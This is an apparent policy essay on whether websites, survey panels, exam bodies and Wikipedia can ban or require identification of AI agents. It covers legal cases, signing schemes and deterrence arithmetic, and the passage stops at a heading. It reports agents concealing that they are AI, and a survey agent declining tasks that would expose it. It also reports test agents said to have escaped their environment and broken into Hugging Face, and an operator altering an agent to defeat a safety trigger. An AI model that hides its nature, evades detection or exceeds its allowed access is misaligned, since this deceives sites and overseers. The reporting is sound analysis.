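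The BOTS Act punishes the brokers who use the software, whereas Amazon wants to hold an agent's maker responsible. Ticketmaster won a case of this kind in 2007, before the Act existed, against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy tickets in bulk. Goldman asks whether RMG's customers would be the only proper defendants under the Perplexity ruling. He suggests that courts may have to look more closely at how much a software company helps its users, which could lead to inconsistent decisions and expensive trials.

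### When competition law limits exclusion

A company that dominates its market may have less freedom to refuse agents than a small shop. The European Commission has been testing this against Meta. In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to exclude companies whose main product is a general-purpose AI chatbot. When the change took effect for existing services in January 2026, ChatGPT and other assistants left WhatsApp in most countries, while Meta's own assistant stayed. Meta said the chatbots strained systems it had built for other purposes.

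The Commission opened an investigation in December 2025. In February 2026 it sent Meta its preliminary view that the company had probably abused a dominant position. It proposed to make Meta readmit its rivals while the investigation continued, arguing that they might otherwise fall permanently behind. Italy's competition authority had already ordered Meta to suspend the new terms there. In March Meta offered to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp in Europe for a year if they paid a fee for their messages. A high enough fee can keep rivals out as effectively as a ban, so a regulator that accepts a fee also has to judge the price. Six months later Amazon blocked Muse, which put Meta on the other side of the argument.

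These chatbots were services that people wrote to on WhatsApp, not agents that operated a customer's account. A 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice is a closer guide to how EU law might treat such agents. It concerned Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars, which Google had refused to make work with the energy company Enel's app for finding and booking charging stations. The court held that a dominant company can break competition law by refusing such a request if it built the platform with outside developers in mind, even if the developer could stay in business without access. The company may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible.

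A dominant shop that excluded agents in Europe would probably rely on that security exception. Prompt injection gives it a serious argument, though a weaker one if its own shopping assistant had similar flaws or if it admitted rival agents that paid. It could also argue that it built its website for human shoppers and never opened it to outside software. A single restaurant or small airline would not need these arguments under competition law, which places no such duty on a company without market power.

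American law gives even dominant companies more freedom. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court reaffirmed that companies may generally choose whom they deal with, with only narrow exceptions. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon's theory threatened competition and consumer choice. The panel mentioned consumer choice when it lifted the injunction, but it did not order Amazon to admit Comet. Amazon remains free to block Comet whenever it can recognise it.

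## Does requiring agents to identify themselves work better than a ban?

A website that bans agents has to detect them, which is hard when they work through a customer's own browser. It could instead require agents to identify themselves and then choose which ones to admit. This works better than a ban if websites admit most agents that identify themselves. If websites use identification mainly to turn agents away, operators (the companies that run agents for their users) have almost as much reason to hide their agents as they would under a ban.

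### Walsh's red flag

In 1865 the British Parliament required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. In *Turing's Red Flag*, Toby Walsh (2015) proposed a similar warning for machines that act on their own. Designers would have to make such a machine unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and it would have to identify itself at the start of every interaction. Machines would also have to identify themselves to each other, so a buyer's bot could tell whether it was bargaining with a car dealer or the dealer's bot.

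Walsh admitted that the 1865 law restricted vehicles more than safety required, and that the railways profited from it. Parliament repealed the law in 1896, and he thought people might also repeal a law on AI once they were used to the technology.

One of his examples was online poker, where he suspected most people would want to know if an opponent was a bot. If bots were labeled, players could leave the table, and the site might not need a ban. But a bot's owner makes money from opponents who do not know they are playing a bot, so the owners who do the most harm would be the least likely to comply.

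Even an honest label of this kind shows only that a machine is present, not which machine it is or who is responsible for it.

### What an identifier would carry

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed an ID similar to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one aircraft and leads to its maintenance record. The ID consists of a set of attributes and a unique string that refers to a single "instance", roughly one user's session with an AI system. They chose to identify instances because two copies of the same model can behave differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them.

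If an agent were booking a hotel room for a customer, a full identifier would name the AI system, its version and its operator. It would link the agent to the customer, perhaps only by confirming that the operator knows who the customer is. It would also list the agent's permissions, such as spending up to $300 before Friday, and give a contact whom the hotel could alert if the agent suddenly made 200 bookings.

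For a first version of an ID, Chan and colleagues suggest three attributes: a document describing the system, a database of past incidents, and links to any agents that created the system or that it created. The links matter when an agent divides a job among other agents. In one of their scenarios, a user's agent creates several others to make scam phone calls, using a different company's AI for each. The police could follow the links from any one call back to the original agent and its user.

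Chan also co-wrote *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which compares linking an agent to a person or company with using a number plate to link a car to its driver. An intermediary could keep the name private and release it only to somebody with a legal reason to ask, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. The paper also suggests separate channels for agents, which a service could close in an emergency without shutting people out.

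These proposals are milder than a rule barring all agents without IDs. Chan and colleagues recommended limited trials, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people, and said that services should still admit agents without IDs. A service could slow such agents down.

### How an agent signs a request

The name an agent sends with its request is weak evidence of its identity, because any program can send the same name. In May 2025 Cloudflare proposed a remedy called Web Bot Auth, which *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes in detail. Suppose an operator runs its agents from the web address agent.example, and one of them requests a page from shop.example.

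1. The operator creates a private key and a matching public key, and publishes the public one in a file at a fixed location on agent.example.
2. Each time the agent sends a request, the operator's software uses the private key to compute a signature. The signature covers at least the shop's domain, the time of signing and an expiry time. The request also states where to find the public key.
3. The shop, or a company that screens visitors for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
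4. If the signature is valid, the shop knows that whoever controls the private key for agent.example signed the request. It can then admit the agent, limit how much it does or block it.

A thief who copies the signed request cannot use it at a different shop, because the signature covers shop.example. The thief might be able to reuse it at the same shop until it expires. The draft standard recommends expiry within 24 hours, but Cloudflare advises about a minute because it does not check whether it has seen a request before.

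A stolen private key is more serious. The operator can only remove the matching public key from its file, and each site will keep accepting the stolen key until it next updates its copy of the file. The operator can then publish a new key without losing its reputation, because sites recognise the operator by its web address, not its key.

The signature identifies the operator, but it does not show who the customer is or what the customer has allowed. The hotel in the earlier example would know whom to call about the 200 bookings, but not whether the agent had permission to make any of them. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes adding lines to each request that state whom the agent represents and what it intends to do, along with a token linking it to the user's account. The site would still have to trust that the stated intention was true. Reyzelman (2026) writes in *Intent, Not Identity*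 that an identity layer will show a site who is seeking access, but not whether to grant it.

### Which agents identify themselves?

Few agents identified themselves at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. For seven agents, developers had published the stable names and network addresses that a website needs to recognise them. Six agents used a name like the Chrome browser's and connected from home or local network addresses, which made their visits look like a person's. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its requests.

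The researchers did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose what they are without documenting it. The count is nearly a year old, and several large companies have since begun signing requests. Google signs some requests from its Google-Agent, though it calls the system experimental and advises websites to keep relying mainly on network addresses. Visa and Mastercard have built schemes for agents' payments that use the same method. The IETF, the body that develops the internet's technical standards, adopted Web Bot Auth as an official draft in September 2026.

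Meta appears to have joined them. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura, a researcher at the bot-detection company DataDome, noticed that Meta had been signing some requests from its Muse assistant since about 12 October. Meta had not announced the change, and Segura saw only a relatively small number of signed requests. The signing began about three weeks after Amazon blocked Muse, in part for not identifying itself. The timing suggests that exclusion can push an operator to identify its agent, but Meta has not given its reasons.

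An agent that identifies itself may still ignore a website owner's instructions. According to TollBit (2026), a company that helps websites charge AI visitors, Google-Agent identifies itself but generally ignores robots.txt on the grounds that a user asked for the page. Owners who object can still use the agent's name to block it.

Signing also puts all of an operator's customers under one name. Suppose 10,000 people use the same assistant at a shop, and one of them uses it to test stolen card numbers. If the shop can see only the operator, it must either put up with the thief or block the other 9,999 customers too. In November 2026 Cloudflare offered websites a partial solution, a Hashed User ID, which lets them act against one account behind a shared agent. (A hash is a code that software computes from other data and that is hard to turn back into the original.)

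Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) argues that a website should be able to hold users accountable when they act through an agent, just as if they had visited in person, according to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026). Cloudflare sells websites controls for doing this, so it has an interest in the argument. Its main proposals cover only agents that run on their operators' servers, and these agents are already the easiest to recognise.

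### When does it pay to declare?

Suppose an operator gains 1 each time a website serves its agent, and websites serve 30% of the agents that declare themselves. Declaring is then worth 0.3 on average. If the operator hides its agent, websites catch it 20% of the time, and the operator then loses 0.5. Hiding is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average, so a sensible operator hides. If websites served 90% of declared agents, declaring would be worth 0.9, and the operator would do better to declare even though websites still caught only 20% of hidden agents.

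More generally, let *d* be the share of declared agents that websites serve, *p* the chance of catching a hidden one, and *L* the operator's loss when that happens. The operator does better by declaring an agent if *d* is greater than 1 − *p*(1 + *L*). Under a ban, *d* is zero. The table shows how high *p* or *L* would have to be to make hiding the worse choice.

| Declared agents served | Detection rate needed if the loss is 0.5 | Loss needed if the detection rate is 20% |
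|---|---|---|
| 0% (a ban) | More than 67% | More than 4 |
| 30% | More than 47% | More than 2.5 |
| 50% | More than 33% | More than 1.5 |
| 90% | More than 7% | None |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a labelling rule can fail in the same way as a ban. A website that serves 30% of declared agents still has to catch nearly half of the hidden ones. Stock exchanges can rely on their members to label orders from algorithms because the exchanges accept labelled orders and a firm that mislabels them risks its licence. A shop can usually do little more than close the customer's account, which does the operator almost no harm.

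Websites often give operators little reason to declare their agents. A presentation to the IETF about Google's reCAPTCHA called agents "guilty by association", because anti-abuse systems treat automation as a warning sign. Some websites have used broad rules that block customers' agents along with the programs that collect training data, according to a study reported by eCommerceNews US. United bans even agents that declare themselves, unless the airline has given written permission. Perplexity declined to label Comet's assistant on Amazon because Amazon would have used the label to block it.

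A website can serve a larger share of agents without letting every agent do everything. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose a file in which a site lists what agents may do there. A travel site could let agents check seats but require a person to confirm payment, and a forum could limit them to ten posts an hour. The file would be voluntary, like robots.txt, and Marro and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot give operators a motive to comply. It would help operators who are willing to follow a site's rules but whose agents are currently blocked.

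Admitting declared agents also affects the people whom websites mistake for machines. In the earlier example, a detector flags 18,000 of 20,000 visits by agents and mistakenly flags 9,800 of 980,000 visits by people. If three-quarters of the agents' visits became declared ones, only 5,000 hidden visits would remain. The detector would flag 4,500 of those and the same 9,800 visits by people, so visits by people would make up 69% of those flagged, up from 35%. The site would then have good reason to make the detector less strict. It could do so if it served 90% of declared agents, because catching only about 7% of hidden ones would be enough to make hiding a worse choice than declaring.

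This reasoning applies to operators whom websites would be glad to serve. Every website will soon refuse a fraudster who declares an agent, so the first row of the table always applies to fraudsters. An identification rule therefore has to give well-behaved operators a reason to declare their agents, and it needs enough detection to deal with the rest.

### Do disclosure laws reach agents?

Governments could require agents to identify themselves. Since July 2019, California has forbidden using a bot to deceive a person in the state about its artificial identity in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) compares agent identifiers to laws of this kind, but California's is much narrower than Walsh's proposal. It defines a bot as an online account whose actions are all, or nearly all, automated, which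 excludes the account of a customer who only occasionally sends an agent to a shop. There may also be no person for the agent to deceive, because software reads the form it fills in.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026, may reach further. One part requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. Another requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect its origin. Neither mentions an agent that clicks a button or sends a payment.

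*Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, written before that date by the research organisation GovAI, argues that the marking duty probably covers such actions. It reasons that an action is plausibly an output, and that labels would serve the Article's purpose by preventing people from mistaking automated likes and shares for public opinion. It adds that agents could include the labels in the data sent with each request, and that others should be able to verify who made a label and whether anyone has altered it. Web Bot Auth signatures could meet much of that requirement.

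The wording of the Article gives opponents of GovAI's reading a good argument, because a click is not obviously audio, an image, video or text. A company that faces fines will not want to guess what counts as "output". GovAI hoped that a code of practice would settle the question, but following such a code is voluntary. If a court adopted GovAI's reading, hiding an agent would be unlawful in Europe, but websites could still refuse to serve the agent. An operator that expected them to refuse would still have a commercial reason to hide its agent despite the legal risk.

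### The AI AGENT Act

A bill in the US Senate would give agents access to large online platforms in return for identifying themselves. People could appoint an agent to act for them, and the platforms would have to admit it "on the same terms as a user", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The bill covers platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). Senator Mark Warner released a draft on 29 June 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market*) and introduced the bill on 21 July.

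In return, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could remove it from the register. The agent would need the user's express authorisation, which the user could revoke, and a record of everything it did. It could not benefit its provider at the user's expense. The platform could set security conditions and cut off a malicious agent, but it would have to report refusals to the FTC. In the earlier calculation, the bill would raise the share of declared agents that large platforms serve, whereas a disclosure rule alone would only add a penalty for agents that hide.

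Registration would also impose duties on providers. They could not use customers' data for advertising, for instance, which Davis Wright Tremaine expects to strain companies that depend on advertising. Suppose that such duties reduced the value of declaring by 0.25 per task, from 0.9 to 0.65. A provider would then gain slightly less by declaring than the 0.7 it could get by hiding.

The bill leaves that option open. It creates a separate means of access for registered agents but does not address an agent that controls the customer's own browser and uses the website as the customer would, the way Comet's assistant does on Amazon.

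Goodman doubts that the duties are enforceable yet. Investigators would need reliable records of why an agent did what it did, and current systems do not produce them. If an agent buys the wrong thing, it may have misjudged what its user wanted or favoured its provider, and investigators may be unable to tell which happened. She also questions how independent the registrar would be, because a 2026 Supreme Court decision upheld the president's power to fire commissioners of agencies such as the FTC.

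When he introduced the bill, Warner cited an incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A register of shopping agents would not have stopped them, because they broke in instead of asking for admission and so had nothing to gain by identifying themselves.

### Refusing agents without an owner

Some proposals would exclude any agent that cannot show who is responsible for it. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) proposed that each autonomous robot have a legal custodian on an official register, much like a motor vehicle. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, apply the same principle to software. A company cannot trade until it registers, and a ship cannot lawfully make an international voyage without a flag state. Under their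 scheme, an agent likewise could not do significant business until a register linked it to an identified person or company.

Requiring agents to identify themselves is meant to deal with "orphan agents", whose deployers have died, dissolved or concealed themselves. It also addresses a perverse incentive described by the legal scholar Noam Kolt. Under US agency law, a principal's liability can depend on how much control the principal had, so an operator might escape blame by controlling its agent less. If the operator had to record the limits of the agent's authority beforehand, it would find it harder to claim later that it had never considered them.

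Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own design, but concede that its benefit depends on how many agents register and how many businesses refuse the rest. If only one bank in ten insists on registration, an orphan agent can use the other nine. They also discuss a scheme by Kevin Werbach with three levels of registration. The second level gives deployers some legal protection to encourage them to register. The third adds a bond, money set aside to pay for any harm the agent does.

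According to Blycha and colleagues, no national digital identity system covers agents yet, though Estonia is testing identity codes for them. A draft law in Vietnam would give software an electronic identity that officials could link to its owner.

### Forged and borrowed identifiers

Attackers have a reason to steal an ID that people trust. Chan and colleagues list three attacks: altering an ID on its way to the website, inventing one and attributing it to a reputable company, and attaching a genuine one to a different agent. Encryption and signatures defend against the first two. The third is harder to prevent, because an attacker who has stolen a key or hijacked the agent can send requests with valid signatures. An innocent user may then be held responsible for what the attacker's agent did, so Chan and colleagues warn investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive.

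People can also lend an identifier, or use an approved agent to buy something and pass it on, as adults do when they buy alcohol for minors. The lender risks their reputation, but a website would struggle to trace the transfer.

A fraudster may not need to steal anything, because anyone can register a new web address, publish a key and sign requests correctly. The signature shows that the requests come from that address but not that its owner is honest, so somebody has to vouch for newcomers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not carry out the checks it claimed to make. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from its seal, and a 2009 study found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

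Cloudflare itself vets agents and accepts them as "signed agents" if they act for end users, sign their requests and comply with its policy, according to its *The age of agents*. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that operators must apply to one company and generate enough traffic to qualify. A start-up with a few hundred users might sign every request, still not qualify, and then face the same choice as an operator under a ban.

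### Privacy

A persistent identifier can track people the way cookies do. If an agent shows the same one to a pharmacy, a newspaper and a dating site, the three could combine their records and learn a great deal about its user. Chan and colleagues add that governments could force operators to reveal who their users are. Attackers who obtained the records could pick out valuable targets and plant hidden instructions on the websites their agents visit most.

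Operators can reduce this risk by giving each website a different code for the same user, as personhood credentials do. But the operator still knows which codes belong to the same user, and the website has to trust it to report abuse honestly. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) summarises the difficulty: a system that limits what visitors do can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. Personhood credentials give up some decentralisation, because websites must trust the issuer.

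The objection is weaker for some uses than for others. A customer who pays by card has already given the shop a name, so linking the agent to that customer reveals little more. Somebody who sends an agent to read about an illness could have read the same pages anonymously, and would lose that anonymity if agents had to identify themselves for every use. This is a good reason to follow Chan and colleagues in asking for identifiers when an agent reaches the payment page but not when it first opens the site.

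### Agents that people run themselves

All these schemes work best when a company runs the agent. Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the numbers that make it work) and use it to run an agent on a home computer. No company then signs the agent's requests or answers a website's complaints about it.

A model cannot serve as an agent's identifier. Software can compute a hash of a model's weights, but every agent that uses the same release has the same hash, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out. If a million people downloaded the release, the hash would not show which of them was running the agent. Anyone could also change the hash by retraining the model slightly.

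Users could sign for their own agents. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service like Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for small websites to obtain the certificates that secure their connections. Without such a service, a strict identification rule would force people to switch from their own agents to a large company's, even if they run an agent at home to protect their privacy. But a free certificate would show a shop only that the same key had signed two requests. It would give no assurance about the person who holds the key, and a dishonest user could get a new certificate within minutes.

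An agent on a home computer can also work through its user's browser, where a website may not notice it. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) therefore pairs signature checks with limits on what any visitor can do. He suggests spending caps, receipts, a way to undo mistakes, and a fresh confirmation from the customer before anything unusual. A bank that sends a message to the customer's phone before paying $2,000 to a new recipient doesn't have to know whether a person or an agent filled in the form. The check fails only if the agent can also answer the phone, or if the customer habitually approves the agent's requests.

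## What makes a ban hold, and what wears it down?

A ban on machines tends to hold when their owners expect to lose more by breaking it than they gain. Poker sites can rarely impose a loss that large on a bot's owner, but stock exchanges can, because a firm that breaks their rules may lose the licence its whole business depends on.

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker argued that a theory of crime needs no special psychology of criminals and can treat them like anyone else who weighs gains against losses. An offender compares the gain with the expected punishment, which is roughly the chance of punishment multiplied by its size, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine counts as $100. Many people who commit crimes don't calculate like this, but someone who runs a hundred poker bots probably does, because it is a business and they can see both the gain and the expected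 punishment in its books.

### Earnings before closure

Suppose an automated account earns *g* a week after expenses, and the gatekeeper has the same chance *h* of closing it each week. The account lasts 1/*h* weeks on average, so it earns about *g*/*h* in total. The ban deters the owner only if closure costs the owner more than that.

An account that earns $200 a week and has a 5% chance of being closed each week lasts about 20 weeks on average and earns $4,000. If closure costs the owner $1,000, the owner still makes about $3,000 and has reason to open another account. The owner breaks even when the weekly chance of closure is 20%. At 25%, the account lasts about four weeks and earns $800, so the owner loses money on average and has no reason to open one.

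These figures are averages, so someone with a single account might lose it in the first week. An owner with 100 accounts can plan on losing about five a week at the 5% rate, which costs $5,000 against earnings of $20,000. Bot farms are hard to deter partly because closures are an ordinary expense for them.

When a gatekeeper closes an account, the owner loses any money the gatekeeper confiscates, must pay for a new identity to return, and can no longer do whatever else the account allowed. Online, these losses are often small. An owner who withdraws $200 every week and can buy a new identity for $30 loses at most $230. To deter that owner, the gatekeeper would have to close 87% of such accounts each week.

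Gatekeepers can make evading a ban less profitable by sharing blacklists. Suppose the owner has an account at each of ten sites, and each site has a 5% chance of catching its account each week. If the sites act separately, the ten accounts earn $40,000 in total. If all ten sites close the owner's accounts as soon as one site catches the owner, the weekly chance of losing every account is about 40%, and total earnings fall to about $5,000. This works only if the sites can tell that the ten accounts have the same owner, and a mistake at one site would lock an honest customer out of all ten.

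Good records also help a ban hold, because they let a gatekeeper discover violations months later and make an old account hard to replace with a new one that has no history. Physical presence, as in live poker and over-the-board chess, helps more. It makes violators more likely to be caught and makes it harder for them to start again.

The gain depends on the machine's advantage over people, which the gatekeeper does not control. If better software raised the account's earnings to $400 a week, the break-even chance of closure would rise from 20% to 40%. A ban can therefore fail even if enforcement does not get worse.

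In Becker's formula, doubling the penalty deters as much as doubling the chance of detection and usually costs less, so he concluded that rare but severe punishments were more economical. The University of Michigan Population Studies Center's *Mueller-Smith's work contradicts Becker's theory* (2015) reports evidence against this, finding that long prison sentences often turned people into career criminals. That finding may not apply to closed accounts, but a website can seldom take anything from a bot's owner beyond what is in the account. It therefore has to rely mainly on making detection more likely and reducing what the owner gains from breaking the ban.

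### Survey panels

A survey panel is a company that pays people to answer questionnaires and supplies their answers to researchers and pollsters. Respondents work at home, unsupervised, for a dollar or two per survey. Panels have difficulty enforcing a ban on AI agents because almost everything they receive from respondents is text and clicks.

Some surveys don't use a panel and instead post an open link. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that researchers launched in September 2025, expecting about 60 responses. They received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. The survey didn't require an account, so the researchers couldn't block suspected AI respondents by closing their accounts.

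In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested whether an AI agent could pass the checks that panels and researchers rely on. The agent used OpenAI's o4-mini model. For each run, it received an invented person's age, sex, race, education, income, state and party, and it kept a record of its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. Its instructions were about 500 words long and did not tell it how to answer particular questions.

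Researchers commonly include attention checks in surveys, questions that anyone who reads them properly will get right. Westwood gave the agent 20 of these checks 300 times each, and it passed 99.8% of the 6,000 trials. The agent also usually avoided being exposed by "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for an AI model and nearly impossible for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. Succeeding at one would reveal that the respondent is a machine, and the agent declined to try in 97.7% of cases.

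A typical survey cost an agent about five cents to complete and might pay $1.50, so an agent that completed 100 a week would make $145. If its account had a 5% chance of being closed each week, it would make $2,900 on average before the panel caught it. A replacement account may not cost much. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that a researcher, Litman, found people on Facebook buying and selling worker identification numbers for Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

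In Westwood's test, however, the model saved time by generating most of its answers directly, without the slower software that fills in a web page as a person would. The 99.8% therefore measures how plausible the answers were, not how human the agent's behaviour looked. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, add that passing a survey's checks is much easier than staying in a panel undetected, where an agent would need a credible account history and would have to avoid patterns that show up only across many surveys. One of the five researchers works for the panel company Prolific and another used to advise it, but their distinction is sound.

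Researchers have tried to measure how many survey responses come from AI. A study funded by Prolific found likely AI text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and in about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood objected that outsiders could not check the result because Prolific had not let them use its detector. The flagged responses were also poor, whereas AI chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure when the researchers had them take the survey. This suggests that the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts.

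In October, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that many agents but almost no humans failed. The five included checks on how respondents typed and instructions hidden in text that only software would read. The table shows the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five.

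| Source of responses | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People taking the survey in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |
| Commercial AI agents with simple instructions | 100% |

Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from that of people tested in person. The online figures also include people who broke the rules by pasting in text or looking up answers, so they are not counts of agents. The pattern still fits the deterrence account. Zhang and colleagues checked how the platforms with low rates enrol people and found procedures that seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. MTurk, which had the worst results in both studies, stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

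The same study shows how much an agent's running costs matter. Six outside experts built cheap agents to beat the survey without knowing what was in it, and the tests caught every one. A seventh designer, who knew all the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that was never caught on the four tests it tried to beat. But it took 22.5 minutes where people took 8.2, and each run cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1, a loss of more than $5. High costs could stop protecting surveys as AI gets cheaper. If the cost fell by 90%, the same agent would make about 38 cents per survey.

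Closing accounts protects survey panels only from people who want the fee. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 biased responses would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. At $6.23 each, 52 responses would cost about $324, which a foreign government or a campaign could easily afford. The attacker would still need accounts that the panel chose for that poll, and would need to know its tests in advance. But no plausible rate of account closures would make the attack unprofitable, because the attacker gains from changing the poll's result rather than from keeping the accounts.

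Westwood suggests that panels limit how many surveys each account can complete, which would reduce what a bot's owner gains from it, and verify identities repeatedly, which would make the account more likely to be closed. Westwood also suggests that researchers choose respondents themselves, for instance by writing to randomly drawn addresses, so that a bot's owner can't volunteer.

### Exams in the room

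Examinations are easier to protect because the examiner can require candidates to attend in person. During the Covid pandemic, many testing bodies let people sit exams at home while an invigilator watched by camera, and some have since stopped allowing this.

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a British-based body with almost 260,000 members, has restricted remote exams. According to its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*, students could no longer buy remote sittings of on-demand exams from 4 November 2025, and scheduled exams moved into centres from March 2026. Countries without a centre are exempt. ACCA's explanation refers only to evolving technology, but City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* reports that AI tools had made online tests too hard to police. Chief executive Helen Brand said that the sophistication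 of cheating systems was outpacing safeguards.

The Law School Admission Council made the same change to the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, from August 2026. Krinsky's *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* gives security as the main reason and does not mention AI. The council had earlier suspended online testing in mainland China because companies were selling help with cheating. Remote candidates were about 40% of the total but accounted for most of the scores held for investigation, so they were at least one and a half times as likely as other candidates to be investigated. A held score indicates only suspicion, and neither body's announcement estimates how many remote candidates cheated.

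Suppose passing an exam is worth $5,000 to a candidate who would otherwise fail, and getting caught cheating would cost them $50,000 in lost career prospects. A loss on that scale is plausible, since the accountancy body ACCA can remove cheats from its student register. If the chance of getting caught at home is 5%, the expected gain is $4,750 and the expected loss is $2,500, so cheating is worth the risk. If the chance is 30% in an exam hall, the expected gain falls to $3,500 and the expected loss rises to $15,000, so the same penalty is enough to deter cheating.

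In-person exams burden honest candidates with travel. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*, written for accountancy students, reports complaints that Northern Ireland had one centre and that Devon and Cornwall had none. One student faced a 280-mile round trip. ACCA offers disabled candidates adjustments at its centres, and the LSAT allows secure remote testing for people whose medical needs rule out a centre.

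The exam hall's advantage also depends on what people can carry into it unnoticed. Wearable devices are becoming more sophisticated and increasingly contain AI. *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments*, sent by England's exam regulator, Ofqual, on 18 November 2026, tells exam boards to have invigilators trained to spot these devices by summer 2027 and adds that boards cannot rely on invigilators alone. Organisers of top chess events already search players with scanners, but a school with 200 candidates in a gymnasium is unlikely to do the same.

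Ofqual has concluded that detection may not be enough for work that students write without supervision. It plans to propose changes to this kind of assessment in A-level history and English, taken mostly by 18-year-olds, because examiners increasingly cannot tell whether an essay is the student's own. Moving all assessment into exam halls also has a drawback. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams 'the worst thing we could do'* (2026), a university provost objects that "going analogue" tests students' skills poorly. An employer who expects graduates to use AI may learn little from an exam that forbids it. However, a student who has never written an essay unaided may not be able to judge one that AI has written.

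### Wikipedia's licensed bots

Wikipedia can't enforce a ban by withholding wages or searching a room, and anyone can open an account for free. It has had bots since 2002, and its bot policy requires them to be harmless, useful, approved, and run from an account separate from their operator's. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of volunteers, supervises approvals for the English edition. Approved bots do repetitive work such as correcting common misspellings.

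Other language editions of Wikipedia have allowed much more automated writing. By 2014 Lsjbot, a program that uses no language model, had written 2.7 million short articles, mostly about living things and places, for the Swedish edition and the editions in two Philippine languages.

Approval gives a bot's operator something to lose, since an approved bot may work at a scale that would get an unapproved one blocked. It does less to restrain an operator who never applies. In early March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing the English Wikipedia and created several articles, mostly on AI safety and forecasting. Volunteers, who check every new article, flagged the writing as AI-generated on 6 March. When they asked, the account replied that it was an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. Editors blocked it for running unapproved bot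 scripts. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* reports that the agent accepted on its own blog that the block was within the rules, since it had not applied for approval.

An editor also posted a string of characters meant to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped replying. About a week later it was answering questions again, and the same string had no effect. The editor found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had not disclosed what it was and had ignored warnings, and they blocked it too.

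Older bots stood out because they edited very fast or in great volume, but an agent can edit at a person's pace. Some editors argued that the existing rule against "bot-like editing" already covered agents. That month, editors adopted a stricter guideline on the text itself. They had previously barred AI only from writing whole new articles, but now bar it from generating or rewriting article content, with exceptions for translation and for polishing an editor's own prose, as Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* explains.

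Under the deterrence account, a block is almost no penalty for an agent's operator, so Wikipedia has to reduce what the operator gains. It can do this by deleting the agent's articles. This takes volunteers' time, which is scarce, because somebody has to read what the agent writes, and an agent can write all day. Both of the agents that editors caught in March were easy to recognise, so the episode is little evidence of how many others they missed.

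### How bans erode

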